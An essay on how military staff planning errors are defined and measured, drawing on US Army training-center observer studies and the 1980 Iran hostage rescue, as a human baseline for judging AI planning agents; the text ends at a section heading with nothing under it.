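# How Often Human Military Staffs Get Plans Wrong, and What That Means for Judging AI Agents

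## How a military staff plans, and what counts as an error

A military staff is the group of officers who analyse a situation for a commander, plan the operation and write the orders for the units below. In a US Army battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers divided into companies, the main staff officers are the operations officer, the intelligence officer and the executive officer, who runs the staff's timetable and checks its work. The Army teaches them one planning procedure, the military decision-making process (MDMP), which has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course-of-action development, course-of-action analysis, course-of-action comparison, course-of-action approval and orders production.

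Earlier officers knew the core of the military decision-making process as the estimate. Wampler, Centric and Salter (1998), in *The Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, write that the Army once taught three versions (deliberate, combat and quick), and staffs chose one based on how much time they had. In 1997 the Army merged them into a single process that staffs shorten when they have less time. The names of the steps have barely changed since. The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) describes the steps in detail, though the Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has replaced that manual's planning chapters.

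Armies and researchers are now trying AI agents on military planning. An agent is an AI model that carries out several steps of a task by itself, using tools and its own earlier output. Judging whether an agent is reliable enough means comparing it with something, usually human officers, and measuring how often officers make errors requires first defining an error.

### From one order to the next

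Suppose a brigade orders one of its battalions to seize a bridge by dawn, so that tanks can cross behind it. The order arrives at 14:00. Dawn is at 06:00, and the battalion must start moving at 02:00 to be there in time, which leaves twelve hours. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

Receipt of mission is mostly about scheduling. The commander and staff estimate how much time they have, and the executive officer uses this estimate to set the timetable for every later step. The staff collects maps and the brigade's order, and each section updates its running estimate, a current record of the facts and assumptions in its own field. The step ends when the staff sends the companies a warning order, which gives at least the kind of operation, the rough location, the first timings and any movement or reconnaissance that must begin at once.

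In mission analysis the staff works out its tasks, limits, facts, assumptions and risks before it proposes any solution. The U.S. Army considers this the most important step, because later planning cannot make up for a failure to understand the problem. If the brigade's written order tells a battalion to seize a bridge, that is a specified task. The brigade may not have told the battalion to look for demolition charges under the roadway or take the high ground on the far bank, but the tanks cannot cross unless it does both, so these are implied tasks. Whatever the battalion must do for the mission to succeed is an essential task and belongs in the mission statement. The staff also lists its constraints. Some are set by higher headquarters, such as a no-fire area that the brigade has drawn around a village at the far end of the bridge. Others are physical, such as the Army's own example of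 the number of vehicles that can cross a bridge in a given time.

A staff should list facts and assumptions separately. Suppose photographs show an enemy company dug in on the far bank. The company's presence is a fact, as far as anyone knows. The staff may also expect that no second company will join it before dawn, but that is an assumption, and they should send somebody to check. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* (2015) gives two tests for an assumption: it must be likely to be true, and it must be necessary for planning to continue. The handbook also warns that an unstated assumption can be more dangerous than a stated one that turns out to be false.

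Based on this work, the commander issues an intent and planning guidance for the next step, and the staff sends a second warning order. During mission analysis the staff also sets the criteria it will use to compare options, such as speed and expected losses, so that nobody can change them later to suit a favourite.

A course of action is one candidate way of carrying out the mission. The bridge staff might sketch one in which two companies wade a ford upstream and attack the bridge from behind while the third fires from the near bank, and another in which the whole battalion rushes the bridge in its vehicles. The Army's table of historical planning ratios puts the minimum for attacking a prepared position at three to one, so three companies are just enough against one if all three take part. The Army treats such ratios as a starting point and tells planners not to recommend a course on arithmetic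 alone. Each course must also pass five tests: it must be feasible in the time, space and resources available, acceptable in the losses and resources it would take, suitable to the mission and the commander's intent, distinguishable from the other courses, and complete.

In course-of-action analysis, or war-gaming, the staff plays out each course of action against the enemy's likely responses. The main product is a synchronization matrix, a table of who does what, where, in what order and on what trigger. The bridge staff would discover at this step that the smoke hiding the ford has to start when the lead company reaches the bank, rather than at a fixed time. *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the Marine Corps Association's guide to the Marines' equivalent procedure, lists what a war game provides for the comparison that follows: refined estimates, alternatives in case events turn out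 differently, and a set of courses fit to compare.

Staff officers rank the courses of action against the criteria set earlier, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most. The commander then approves a course, often with changes, and issues final guidance.

Orders production, the last step, turns the approved course of action into text. King (2018), in *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (OC/T stands for observer, coach and trainer), says the operations officer writes the base order while the other sections draft annexes. A company commander reading by torchlight may never reach a vital task that appears only in an annex, such as a search for demolition charges listed in the engineer annex. Company commanders base their own plans on the finished order.

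### One third for the headquarters

As a rule, a commander keeps at most one third of the available time for the headquarters and leaves the rest to subordinate units. The bridge battalion has twelve hours, so its staff may use four. It must give the companies a finished order by 18:00, which leaves them eight hours, until 02:00, to plan, rehearse and prepare. A company commander who applies the same rule keeps two hours and forty minutes and leaves the platoons the rest.

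Four hours is not much time for seven steps. *Planning* (Pitts, 2025), an article by a retired colonel who served as a training-center observer, cites the current manual, which proposes spending 30 percent of the time on mission analysis and 20 percent on developing courses of action. For the bridge, that is 72 minutes and 48 minutes, with two hours left for everything else. Warning orders ease the pressure because they let the companies start before the plan is ready. The cover of the U.S. Army's 1997 manual, *Staff Organization and Operations*, pairs the seven steps with three warning orders. King notes that good subordinate units do not wait for the finished order.

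In Pitts's experience, inexperienced staffs consistently used some of the two thirds of the planning time meant for their subordinates. A staff that issues a faultless order at 21:00 has taken three of the companies' eight hours. This failure is hard to record because it can't be seen from the order alone.

### Four faults under one name

In reports on staff work, "error" can mean at least four different things, and a staff can commit any one without the others.

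Truncation means leaving out or cutting short steps of the procedure, as when the bridge staff is behind schedule at 17:00 and drops the war game. The plan may still be sound if the operations officer has taken bridges before and knows the sequence from memory. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, units with little time often omit steps, and most trainers at the combat training centers (sites where whole units fight a practice opponent while full-time observers watch) hold that dropping a step completely is not a solution. Shortening a step on the commander's instruction is legitimate. If the commander asks for a single course of action, the staff has nothing to compare, so an observer who marks the comparison as missing has recorded the commander's decision as a staff failure. Staffs also carry out some steps in name only. Pitts describes war games held late at night in which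 officer after officer answers "no change".

A staff can complete all seven steps, including the war game, and still send out an order without settling which company goes first. This is an omission, meaning the staff left out something a sound plan needed. Pitts saw this happen in Germany, where an airborne infantry battalion planned a night attack in which four companies would follow one route into a town. The missing order of march came to light only when a company commander asked about it at the end of the rehearsal.

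A wrong move is the opposite fault, in which the staff puts in something false, unsupported or forbidden. The bridge staff might station the third company's guns behind a rise that blocks the crews' view of the far bank, or plan artillery fire inside the no-fire area. The staff may have completed every step and included every necessary item, but one of those items is wrong. When Pitts commanded a tank company, an operations officer once showed him on the map a firing position that had a large hill between it and the objective.

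The last fault is in the plan as a whole. The two companies leave at 02:00, the march to the ford takes two hours, the crossing an hour and a half, and clearing the far bank an hour. Each figure is correct and each task is in the order, but the plan could not work because the battalion would take the bridge at 06:30, half an hour after dawn. The staff's failure to add up the times might be called an omission in its reasoning, but the document itself leaves nothing out. The feasibility test exists to catch this kind of fault, which an examiner who only ticked off the document's contents would miss.

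A plan with omissions and wrong moves can also succeed, because the enemy withdraws or because people lower down repair it. After that rehearsal in Germany, the four company commanders stayed behind to fill the remaining gaps among themselves, and the battalion's leaders never heard of it. An attack's success or failure is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its plan.

### What to divide by

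An error rate is a count of errors divided by something, and the choice of divisor can matter more than the count. For truncation, the natural divisor is the number of steps, but that number varies from text to text. Wampler and colleagues report that the Army's 1993 student text had four main actions in mission analysis and the 1995 text had eleven. The Center for Army Lessons Learned lists eighteen. A staff that skipped one action would have a failure rate of 25 percent, 9 percent or under 6 percent, depending on the list, for much the same lapse.

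Counting omissions requires a list of required items, and the share of items missed can differ greatly from the share of plans that are defective. If ten staffs plan the bridge attack, and a sound plan must contain forty items, there are 400 items in total. If every staff misses two, they miss 20 items, or 5 percent, and all ten plans are defective. If one staff misses twenty and the rest miss none, the item rate is again 5 percent, but only one plan in ten is defective. Both rates are accurate, so someone who wanted to make staffs look good or bad could choose between them. The planning steps also depend on one another, so an early mistake can spoil later work, and the whole fails more often than any single step (the effect known as compounding).

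Wrong moves have no such list, because there is no fixed number of false things a staff might write. Dividing by the number of statements in the plan would let a staff lower its error rate by adding filler. Counting errors per plan is safer, and for a plan that could not work, the number of plans is the only divisor that makes sense.

People also have to write the list of forty items and decide what satisfies each one. In Pitts's example of an order to cross a river, an immature staff copies "conduct river crossing" into its list of tasks and moves on, while a mature staff asks where the river is narrow enough and the banks firm enough for a bridge. An examiner who checks only whether the task is on the list gives both staffs full marks. The result also depends on when the plan is graded. Someone reading the written order would count a missing order of march as an omission, but someone watching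 the attack may see no error if a commander corrected it in between.

For these reasons a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of stated people on a stated task under stated conditions, has to specify who planned, how long they had and who graded them. Planners differ greatly in experience. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, writes that many battalion planners are young and inexperienced, and that even the executive officer and operations officer have probably had little practice in leading a staff through the process. The staffs that Pitts observed had always just formed and were planning together for the first or second time. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs which train the procedure before a major exercise consistently do better. Error rates from inexperienced staffs and trained staffs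 are therefore not interchangeable, and which group an agent should be compared with is a separate question.

Planning time varies as much. Army schools give students four to eight hours for planning that units may have to finish in one or two (Perez, 2025). Perez is writing about companies and platoons, but a battalion staff on a school timetable would also differ from one in the field. More time does not guarantee a better plan. Pitts describes a battalion whose officers had been through the Army's schools and had written their plan for seizing an airfield weeks in advance. Beyond the parachute drop, the plan amounted to a route and a circle around the airfield. When the officers were given 15 minutes afterwards, they produced a much better one.

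An AI model that drafts one product, such as a mission statement from an analysis that officers have already finished and checked, performs a single step with clean inputs. An agent that runs the whole process starts from the brigade's order and builds everything after that on its own work. If it misses the demolition charges in mission analysis, they will also be missing from its courses of action, war game and order unless the agent or a person notices. It also has to send warning orders on time, replace assumptions with facts as reports come in, and know when to go back a step. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (large-scale combat operations) describes a division headquarters repeating the steps in battle through its daily meetings, with a morning update serving as a fresh mission analysis and each day's decisions going out as new orders. Even a low error rate for drafting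 mission statements covers only one step of this process.

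## What US Army training-center observers have recorded, 1986 to 2026

Much of the written evidence on how US Army staffs plan under pressure comes from observers at the combat training centers. Around 1990 the Army had three of these centers for brigades and smaller units: the National Training Center in California, the Joint Readiness Training Center, and the Combat Maneuver Training Center in Germany. The Army trained division and corps staffs, which are above the brigade level, through the Battle Command Training Program, since renamed the Mission Command Training Program.

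### How observers watch a staff

A brigade's visit to the National Training Center, called a rotation, lasted fourteen days in this period and usually included eight battles. Observers followed the staff through the planning and the fight, then led an after action review, in which they discussed with the unit what had happened and why. The unit also received a written "take-home package" to help it decide what to train next. *The Requirement for an Abbreviated Military Decision-Making Process in Doctrine* (Garcia, 1993), an Army major's thesis at the staff college, describes these packages as narrative notes on each battle, sorted by function (fire support, intelligence, supply and so on).

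The program for divisions and corps had two parts. RAND, a research institute that studied it for the Army, describes a week-long seminar of decision exercises and doctrine workshops, followed by a computer-driven exercise in which the staff used its own equipment. Observers critiqued the exercise in reviews modelled on those in California.

The observers at the National Training Center had no standard form. According to Garcia, they wrote from their training, experience and own understanding of doctrine, and did not score staffs against a mission training plan, the Army's published list of a unit's tasks and standards. In his example, one observer notes that a staff did its mission analysis incorrectly because it overlooked some of its tasks, while another misses the oversight and notes that the staff conducted mission analysis. Anyone counting the notes would record the same work once as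 a failure and once as a success. Garcia also concedes that doctrine did not define its standards well, so observers judged plans without a set limit on how much a staff could miss and still pass.

Garcia sorted the observers' remarks under the nine steps of the Army's procedure at the time and found few or none on receipt of the mission, the first exchange of information between commander and staff, and approval of the finished order. He concluded that nobody had been watching those steps. So a lack of criticism in these records is not evidence that a staff did a step well.

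### Steps dropped, 1986 to 1990

*Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* (Fallesen, 1993) reviews twenty years of studies for the Army Research Institute, the Army's behavioural-science laboratory, and reproduces several sets of observer findings. The oldest set comes from the Army's lessons-learned database. In autumn 1989 an analyst searched the database for entries from April 1986 to May 1989 that pointed to systemic problems in command, and the institute's researchers picked out 33 of them, nearly all from the National Training Center.

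Several of the 33 notes record extreme cases of staffs cutting planning short. One observer wrote that a staff had not used the planning process at all, and another that the planners had run through an execution checklist and done no planning. Other notes describe smaller lapses. A battalion commander skipped the war game and was then surprised by the enemy's actions. Another unit chose the sites for its obstacles before anyone knew the commander's intent. A third staff thought of many options while war-gaming but lost them because it wrote none of them down. The notes are good evidence of the kinds of fault that occur, but they don't show how often, because the researchers chose them for describing problems.

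In 1990 the Center for Army Lessons Learned sent a team to the National Training Center to find out why battalion and brigade staffs planned badly. The team included specialists from the infantry, engineer, intelligence and other Army schools, and watched a brigade and its two battalions for ten of the fourteen days, through five battles. Garcia summarises three main findings. Staffs did not understand the details of the planning process, so they often skipped steps or did them poorly, which led to flawed plans. The process was too long and difficult to use when time was short. Staffs also failed to identify the critical steps and make sure they completed at least those.

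Another team, whose work Garcia also summarises, followed one battalion and its parent brigade through two missions. It concluded that the staffs shortened the planning process by neglecting steps, rather than by spending less time on each. The commander decided which products the staff would make, then developed a single plan with the executive officer and the operations officer, whether or not they knew enough about the enemy.

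The difference between skipping a step and rushing it matters when measuring error. A staff that rushes the war game still plays out some of the enemy's moves and may catch a few problems. If the staff skips the war game, its order can look much the same on paper even though nobody has tested it against an opponent.

The most methodical of these early observations covers a single battalion staff. An observer from the Center for Army Lessons Learned used a data-collection form designed by the Army Research Institute during three missions of a rotation. Fallesen reports that the staff never followed the decision-making process or produced a standard estimate, and that the commander did nearly all the planning alone. The planners considered two options in each of the first two missions and one in the third, and each time only one option was feasible. The observer saw no recognisable war-gaming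 and no contingency plans, and recorded that the plans failed very early.

This observer worked from a list, so a missing step in his record is one he looked for and did not see. Most of the other notes can't establish that. But he watched only one staff, mainly to try out the form, and he alone judged what he saw.

Officers who went to war soon afterwards described the same habit. In a survey of commanders and staffs from the 1991 Gulf War, which Fallesen cites, 1,396 of the 1,667 people who answered the question (84 percent) called the estimate process adequate, but only 6 percent said they had not abbreviated it. One battalion commander who took part had built his plan with a few of his staff and war-gamed a single course of action. These officers had far longer than usual to plan their opening attack, so lack of time cannot explain all the shortcuts.

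### Garcia's tally of eighteen units

Garcia tried to turn the observers' notes into rates. He collected the take-home packages from seven rotations between 1989 and 1992 and found usable ones for thirteen battalions and five brigades, which he estimates were about 30 percent of the force that trained at the center. For most steps, he asked whether the staff had done the step and, separately, whether it had done it well. In the table below, the last column is the product of the first two.

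| Task | Observers said the staff or commander did it | Share of those done well | Done, and done well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander's planning guidance | 70% | 25% | 18% |
| Time plan | 88% | 18% | 16% |
| War game | 29% | 25% | 7% |
| Briefing back the plan to the commander | 88% | 25% | 22% |
| Rehearsal | 65% | 34% | 22% |

For every task except the war game, most units did the work but did it badly. For example, 88 percent made a time plan, but only 16 percent made a useful one. The usual fault was that the plan left out tasks, often because only part of the staff had drawn it up.

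All the staffs did mission analysis, but 30 percent missed at least one of their tasks, an omission that carries through every later step. All developed at least one course of action, but only 45 percent developed several. No observer noted that a finished plan had enough detail.

Garcia found that details the staff had not worked out in the war game came up at the rehearsal, where the commander and staff tried to settle them on the spot and the rehearsal turned into a discussion. One observer described a commander who asked for questions at the end and got very few. As the meeting broke up, the subordinate commanders surrounded the operations officer and the executive officer to ask about specific problems.

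Garcia's percentages are less reliable than they look. They are shares of the observers' remarks, and for most of them he doesn't give the number of remarks. The numbers he does give are tiny: one favourable and one unfavourable remark on comparing courses of action, and four on refining the order after a rehearsal. He merged remarks on the same subject within one battle but counted remarks on different battles separately, so battalions whose observers wrote more have more influence on the percentages.

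He also reports some of his percentages inconsistently. By his own arithmetic, staffs war-gamed effectively on 7 percent of all occasions. In one passage he says that 7 percent of the war games were effective, though the correct figure is 25 percent, and in his conclusions he treats the 7 percent as a share of units. He gives the share of staffs with adequate guidance from the commander as 18 percent in one place and 12 percent in another.

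Garcia checked his war-gaming figure of 29 percent against a 1988 field survey by the Center for Army Lessons Learned, in which observers reported on war-gaming in two rotations. Staffs war-gamed 37 percent of the time in one and 60 percent in the other. The second figure was high largely because one of the three battalions war-gamed every time it planned. Garcia says the figure would fall to 33 percent without that battalion. The survey gives his result some support, but its samples were so small that one staff could move the rate by 27 points.

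In the same survey, 55 percent of units kept to the rule that leaves subordinates two thirds of the available time, and units accomplished their mission and specified tasks only 30 percent of the time. These units were fighting a practised opponent, so the low success rate does not measure planning alone.

In another of Garcia's examples, an observer timed one battalion's planning over six battles. The staff used more than 55 percent of the available time in the first battle, then 55, 39, 40, 29 and finally 32 percent. Within about two weeks, with coaching from observers, it had come down to roughly the one third that doctrine allows, which left its companies more time. A human baseline would therefore differ depending on whether it was taken when the staff was new to the work or after intensive coaching.

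### The percentages of 1991 and 1992

The best-known figures come from two lists that the Center for Army Lessons Learned compiled in 1992 and Fallesen reprinted as appendices. One has 23 entries on brigades and smaller units at the three training centers, and the other covers exercises by divisions and corps. The main entries on planning follow.

| Figure | What observers reported | Level | Sample |
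|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | Missions run without a clear understanding of the commander's intent for fire support | Brigade and below, National Training Center | Not given |
| 70% | Fire support plans that did not support the commander's scheme | Brigade and below, National Training Center | Not given |
| 73% | Reconnaissance plans that were uncoordinated, unmanaged and unfocused | Brigade and below, three centers | Not given |
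| 64% | Plans that were unsatisfactory | Division and corps | About 20 exercises |
| 76% | Staffs that did not develop viable plans or plan in parallel | Division and corps | About 20 exercises |
| 78% | Orders that were technically incorrect | Division and corps | About 20 exercises |

Fallesen misreports the 76 percent figure in his main text. He writes that 76 percent of staffs at the combat training centers did no parallel planning, meaning that they did not let subordinate units plan at the same time as they did, and he credits the figure to the list for brigades and below. It appears only in the list for divisions and corps, where it covers staffs that did not "develop viable plans nor conduct parallel planning". The usual version of the figure therefore puts the failure at the wrong level and leaves out the lack of viable plans.

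The figure is also hard to reconcile with the entry above it. A plan that is not viable can hardly be satisfactory, so the share of unsatisfactory plans should be at least 76 percent, but the listed share is 64 percent. The analysts either used different totals for the two entries or judged them by different standards.

The percentages in the list appear to have been calculated from different totals. If the analysts had divided by twenty exercises throughout, every percentage would be a multiple of five, but of the seven different values (53, 58, 64, 73, 75, 76 and 78), only 75 is. No single total close to twenty gives all seven. Perhaps the analysts counted only the exercises in which an observer had commented on the point, or counted orders in one line and units in another. The summary at the front of Fallesen's review, that over 60 percent of units in the program produced unsatisfactory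 plans, is a fair reading of the 64 percent. However, the list does not define "unsatisfactory" or "viable", so the reader cannot tell what a plan had to contain to avoid being called unsatisfactory.

The 68 percent figure does appear where Fallesen says it does, but it has a different weakness. The analysts added that the commander's statement of intent may not have been clear. If so, some of the fault lies with commanders, not the officers who planned the fire. A baseline for staff error would have to separate the two, just as a test of an AI agent would have to separate the agent's own mistakes from those caused by a badly written task.

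Some entries are hard to classify as errors. Observers reported that 75 percent of the divisions and corps wrongly predicted the outcome of close operations, the fighting between forces in contact. Even an excellent staff would get some of these predictions wrong because the opponent is free to choose his moves, so a wrong prediction is a different kind of fault from an order that sends a unit to the wrong grid square.

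Thirteen of the 23 entries for brigades and below have no percentage, including most of those closest to the planning process. Observers wrote that battalion staffs did not understand how to foresee events through war-gaming, or war-gamed in too little detail. They also wrote that the intelligence officer rarely played an uncooperative enemy and was usually the only person analyzing the enemy and terrain. The analysts did not record how many staffs had these problems. Fallesen warns that his review gives no solid indication of how large or frequent the problems are, but he argues that they cannot be rare accidents, because so many studies using different methods found them.

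Researchers at the Army Research Institute used the Army Command and Control Evaluation System to measure what share of a division plan's elements (missions, boundaries, schedules, assigned units) stayed in force for as long as the staff had intended. The average across six division exercises was 72 percent, and individual scores ranged from 40 to 98. These divisions usually left their subordinates enough time, which the battalions in California often failed to do.

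Fallesen also describes in detail how Castro and colleagues applied the instrument to an experienced division staff during a five-day exercise in 1991. Of 32 plan elements, 19 (59 percent) remained in effect, but only 10 percent of the plans the division carried out lasted as long as intended. These figures show how far a plan rate can fall below an item rate. The division issued only a fifth of its orders early enough for subordinates to carry them out fully on time.

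This measure depends less on an observer's opinion, but a staff that changes its plan may be responding sensibly to events. In this exercise, the most common change was to assign more forces against an enemy who was stronger than the division had expected, so at least some of the changes resulted from a planning mistake.

### RAND's studies and the later 1990s

In the RAND study *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, Grossman (1994) drew on several sources and similarly found that battalion staffs had difficulty producing adequate plans, managing the preparation for battle and influencing the fight once it began. Reporting on the battalion's command radio net was also inadequate. He recommended better training at home bases, simpler reporting, and digitising planning and preparation, which people now hope to improve with AI agents.

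Hallmark and Crowley (1997), in *Company Performance at the National Training Center*, studied the companies that receive a battalion's order. They judged that companies could handle basic planning adequately but not complex planning, and that they planned better than they executed. Control of direct fire, meaning fire from tanks and infantry at targets they can see, was particularly weak. The result of a battalion's order therefore also depends on companies that have trouble with complex planning and crews who may shoot badly.

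Observers also recorded strengths, which later writers rarely repeat. *Command and Control BOS*, a list of trends from the Joint Readiness Training Center in 1997, describes time management as a strength among brigades. It also praises the way they cleared artillery fire, which means checking that no friendly troops are in the target area before firing. ("BOS" stands for battlefield operating system, the Army's term at the time for a function such as fire support.) Observers in California had criticised time management in battalions and brigades a few years earlier. The difference could reflect improvement, a different center or different observers.

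By contrast, Smith (1998), in *Incorporating Feedback Into the Military Decisionmaking Process to Improve Decisionmaking Performance*, used only the negative trends from two centers, because he wanted to explain what goes wrong. His analysis therefore leaves out the strengths that observers had listed beside the faults. He proposed that every staff hold a short after action review as soon as it had produced its order. This timing is sensible because a review after the battle finds errors too late to save the plan, and by then the staff will remember the result better than the reasoning.

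### What recent observers add

The more recent record is mostly articles by individual officers, who describe the problems they saw and how to fix them. They seldom report how many staffs they watched or how many made a given mistake.

Similar faults recur across these accounts. Pitts's 2025 complaint that inexperienced staffs use up their subordinates' time would have fitted any take-home package that Garcia read. In California, subordinate commanders crowded round the operations officer after a rehearsal, and Pitts saw something very similar with the airborne battalion in Germany.

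The war game has had a similar history. The 1990 observers saw staffs skip it, whereas Pitts describes staffs holding it late at night in name only, a change that a yes-or-no checklist would count as an improvement.

In The Company Leader's *Operationalizing the Battle Staff in Garrison*, an undated article on a website for Army leaders, an observer at the National Training Center writes that he ran nearly 120 after action reviews there. He attributes most friction to the units themselves or to the size and difficulty of the environment. He recommends common procedures and practice at the home base to reduce self-inflicted friction, and exercises that reproduce the harsh conditions to prepare units for the environment. A tally of causes across those reviews would be one of the better data sets in this field, but he gives none, so "most" is an experienced observer's impression. The Company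 Leader's *Improving Company Performance in Offensive Operations*, also undated, reports numerous shortfalls among companies at the center, including in fundamental planning and preparation tasks.

The bigger change is in how writers explain the faults. Garcia mainly blamed doctrine, arguing that the manual of the day gave staffs too little detail on how to develop a course of action, manage time or run a war game, and that different manuals described different methods. Fallesen thought the procedure itself was often too slow and rigid for the situations where staffs had to use it. Scott (2024) and Kuczynski (2023) emphasize young planners and whether a staff has practised together.

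The Army has published far more detailed instructions since Garcia wrote, but officers still describe the faults as common. This suggests that a lack of written detail was not the main cause and that practice matters more than the manual. Without rates from both periods, nobody can say whether staffs now skip the war game less often than the 71 percent of the time that Garcia calculated.

### What the observers could not see

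The observers were there to help units improve, so they had little reason to record what a staff did properly. Fallesen accepts that his own review has a negative tone, because he thought the way to improve planning was to understand failures and correct them. For much of the record, an observer wrote down what needed fixing, an analyst searched the notes for systemic problems, and a researcher chose the relevant ones. Each choice was reasonable, but together they make staffs look worse than a random sample of their work would.

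There is also a bias toward undercounting errors. An observer can record only the omissions he notices, and the second observer in Garcia's example noticed none. Gaps that company commanders repair among themselves may go unrecorded. An impossible timetable may go unnoticed if the enemy disrupts the plan first. Visible acts such as holding a war game are the easiest to check, so the evidence on truncation is probably more reliable than the evidence on omissions and wrong moves. Nobody in this record compared each plan with an agreed list of everything it should have contained.

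The most direct warning about the numbers comes from a RAND briefing on using the National Training Center to test new equipment, doctrine and training. Grossman (1995) argued that experiments there can give important qualitative insights, but that the quantitative data are of limited value because the center's database has gaps and other limitations, a single rotation is a very small sample, and the training environment itself affects the results. He still considered the center a significant source of data, because staffs there work under high stress that is hard to reproduce elsewhere, and he suggested using it to make simulations of command more realistic.

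Grossman wrote about trials of new equipment and methods, but his points apply equally to error rates. A rotation has one brigade, one opponent and one stretch of desert. Its eight battles are not independent samples, because the same officers plan all of them and learn as they go. If a brigade with an AI agent planned better than the previous month's brigade without one, the difference could come from the officers, the weather or the coaching rather than the agent.

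The observed staffs were also less practised than the staff a commander would hope to take to war. Pitts's staffs were new teams, and Garcia's timed battalion needed several battles to settle into a rhythm. The observers' records therefore describe new teams still learning under hard conditions. Staffs in war also lose people and take in replacements, so these records may be the right comparison for an agent meant to help such a staff. The same figures would be too low a standard for an agent meant to replace a practised staff.

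## The 1980 Iran hostage rescue and its planning

The staffs at the training centers were mostly new teams with a few hours to write an order. The task force that planned the April 1980 attempt to rescue the American hostages in Tehran had five and a half months and all the aircraft and supplies it asked for, but it still had to cancel the mission at its first stop inside Iran.

The main account of what went wrong is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980), usually called the Holloway report after Admiral James Holloway, chair of the six senior officers who wrote it. None of the six had worked on the mission or known of it beforehand. They read the planning documents, interviewed the people in charge and watched night exercises. The Joint Chiefs published a declassified version that August.

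### How the plan was built

Iranians seized the embassy on 4 November 1979, and a small planning cell in the Pentagon began work on military options. General James Vaught took command of the task force on 12 November. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Desert One*, he had fought in three wars but had no experience of special operations or missions involving several services.

A week later Vaught recommended using helicopters. The Navy's RH-53D, normally a minesweeper, had the best combination of range and load and could operate from an aircraft carrier, but it could not reach Tehran without refuelling. In the final plan, eight of them would fly nearly 600 nautical miles by night from the carrier Nimitz to a strip of desert the planners called Desert One. C-130 transport planes would meet them there with fuel and the ground rescue force. The helicopters would take the force to a hideout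 near Tehran before daylight, and the rescue would follow on the second night.

The planners started with four helicopters to carry about 80 people. They raised the number of helicopters to six, then seven, then eight as the rescue force grew and warmer weather reduced what each one could lift. In mid-January they decided that at least seven helicopters had to leave the carrier, six had to be at the refuelling site and five had to reach the hideout. According to the Department of Defense's *DOD Testimony in Rescue Operation* (1980), the six helicopters first sent to the region were enough for the original mission, including spares. By April six was the minimum with no spares, so the heavier load had used up much of the increase to eight.

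The first combined exercise, in December, went badly. The helicopter crews had trouble navigating at night, and the task force replaced nine pilots. By 8 February the commanders had come to believe they could carry out a rescue. Vaught settled on Desert One only in early April, and the Joint Chiefs and President Carter approved the plan on 16 April.

The task force had five and a half months to prepare, but it had to be ready to leave at any moment, so the crews trained in a series of overlapping programs of two or three weeks instead of one long one.

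### Eight sent, five usable

All eight helicopters left the Nimitz in working order on the evening of 24 April. About two hours later, the crew of helicopter 6 saw a warning of possible rotor blade failure. They landed, confirmed the warning on a gauge on the blade, and left the aircraft in the desert. Another helicopter picked them up.

An hour later the rest flew into a cloud of suspended dust, and then into a second, denser one, where the crews lost sight of each other. In the second cloud a power supply on helicopter 5 overheated, and its pilots lost their heading reference and other instruments. They turned back to the carrier about 25 minutes from clear air.

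The other six reached Desert One between 50 and 85 minutes late. Helicopter 2 had lost its hydraulic fluid through a cracked fitting, which burned out a pump, and the crew could not repair it before daylight. That left five usable helicopters, and the mission needed at least six. The commander at the site reported this to Vaught, who recommended stopping the mission, and the President agreed.

Soon after the decision to withdraw, a helicopter making room for another to refuel struck a C-130, killing eight men. Most people remember the mission for this collision. The reviewers found that the direct causes of the cancellation were an unexpectedly high rate of helicopter failure and poor visibility on the way.

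### What secrecy removed from the planning

The rescue depended on surprise, and the reviewers accepted that secrecy had to be the priority, but they objected to how much planning work the task force gave up to maintain it.

Early on, the task force considered bringing in a few people with special operations experience to criticise the plan as it developed. It decided against this to limit the number who knew, so the planners checked their own work. The Joint Chiefs received three briefings on the plan, but without their usual staff analysis, and nobody had set out to find its flaws beforehand. As far as the reviewers could learn, the task force never issued a final written plan before the mission, though parts of it must have existed on paper, because the reviewers cite its weather annex. Vaught knew the drawbacks of this arrangement and tried to make up for them by testing each part of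 the plan in exercises.

The units never rehearsed the whole mission together. On 13 and 14 April, crews practised the desert refuelling with two C-130s and four helicopters. On the night of the mission, there were six helicopters and at least four C-130s at the refuelling site, Desert One, all with their engines running in the dark. The officer in charge had no marked command post, and some helicopter pilots did not know who was giving them orders. The reviewers thought a full rehearsal would probably have exposed such problems, though they did not think better control at Desert One would have saved the mission.

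The Department of Defense testimony, dated less than two weeks after the mission, instead refers to four full-scale rehearsals with all elements of the force. The two accounts may use "full-scale" differently, since the reviewers agree that portions of the force had practised every segment. But the last major exercise ended on 27 March, before Vaught had settled on Desert One, so it can't have been a complete rehearsal of the final plan. The reviewers' version is more credible on this point because they could question the participants and were not defending their own part in the mission.

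The plan also depended on the helicopters having clear air all the way. Forecasters tested their predictions against satellite photographs, and by late February the task force trusted them. But the photographs could not show dust or low cloud beneath an overcast and were of little use at night, so the test was poor at catching the errors that mattered. The assumption of clear air was unsound, and the problem compounded because later decisions relied on it. The planners sent no C-130 ahead to check the weather or guide the helicopters, and they set no minimum visibility for turning back. The crews were to keep in touch by light signals, which work only while they can see one another.

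The task force had information that cast doubt on the assumption. In December 1979 it had obtained an intelligence survey of Iran and taken from it a table showing how often suspended dust occurred, by place and month. The pilots told the reviewers that nobody had warned them about the dust. To protect secrecy, the weather team had no direct contact with the crews, and an intelligence officer carried information between them. The Air Weather Service later concluded that nobody could have forecast the dust on that night. Even if that is true, the planners could have prepared the crews for it.

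Radio silence also meant that nobody told the pilots of helicopter 5 that the C-130s had reached Desert One first and found clear weather there. The pilot said afterwards that he would probably have continued if he had known, and one more working helicopter would have given the mission the minimum number it needed.

The blade warning is a harder case. The Department of Defense testified that further flight was unacceptably dangerous. The reviewers found that the Navy had inspected 210 RH-53D blades, 43 of them because of such warnings, and had never found a crack in the spar, the main structural part of the blade. The manufacturer had calculated that a cracked spar would last more than 27 hours at 120 knots, roughly the speed of the flight, and helicopter 6 was about three hours from Desert One. The Air Force let its crews fly at moderate speeds for up to five hours after a warning. Five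 hours would have been enough to reach Desert One, though not necessarily to finish the mission. The warning had already cut short a training flight, so the reviewers thought the planners should have researched it and briefed the crews.

### How many helicopters would have been enough

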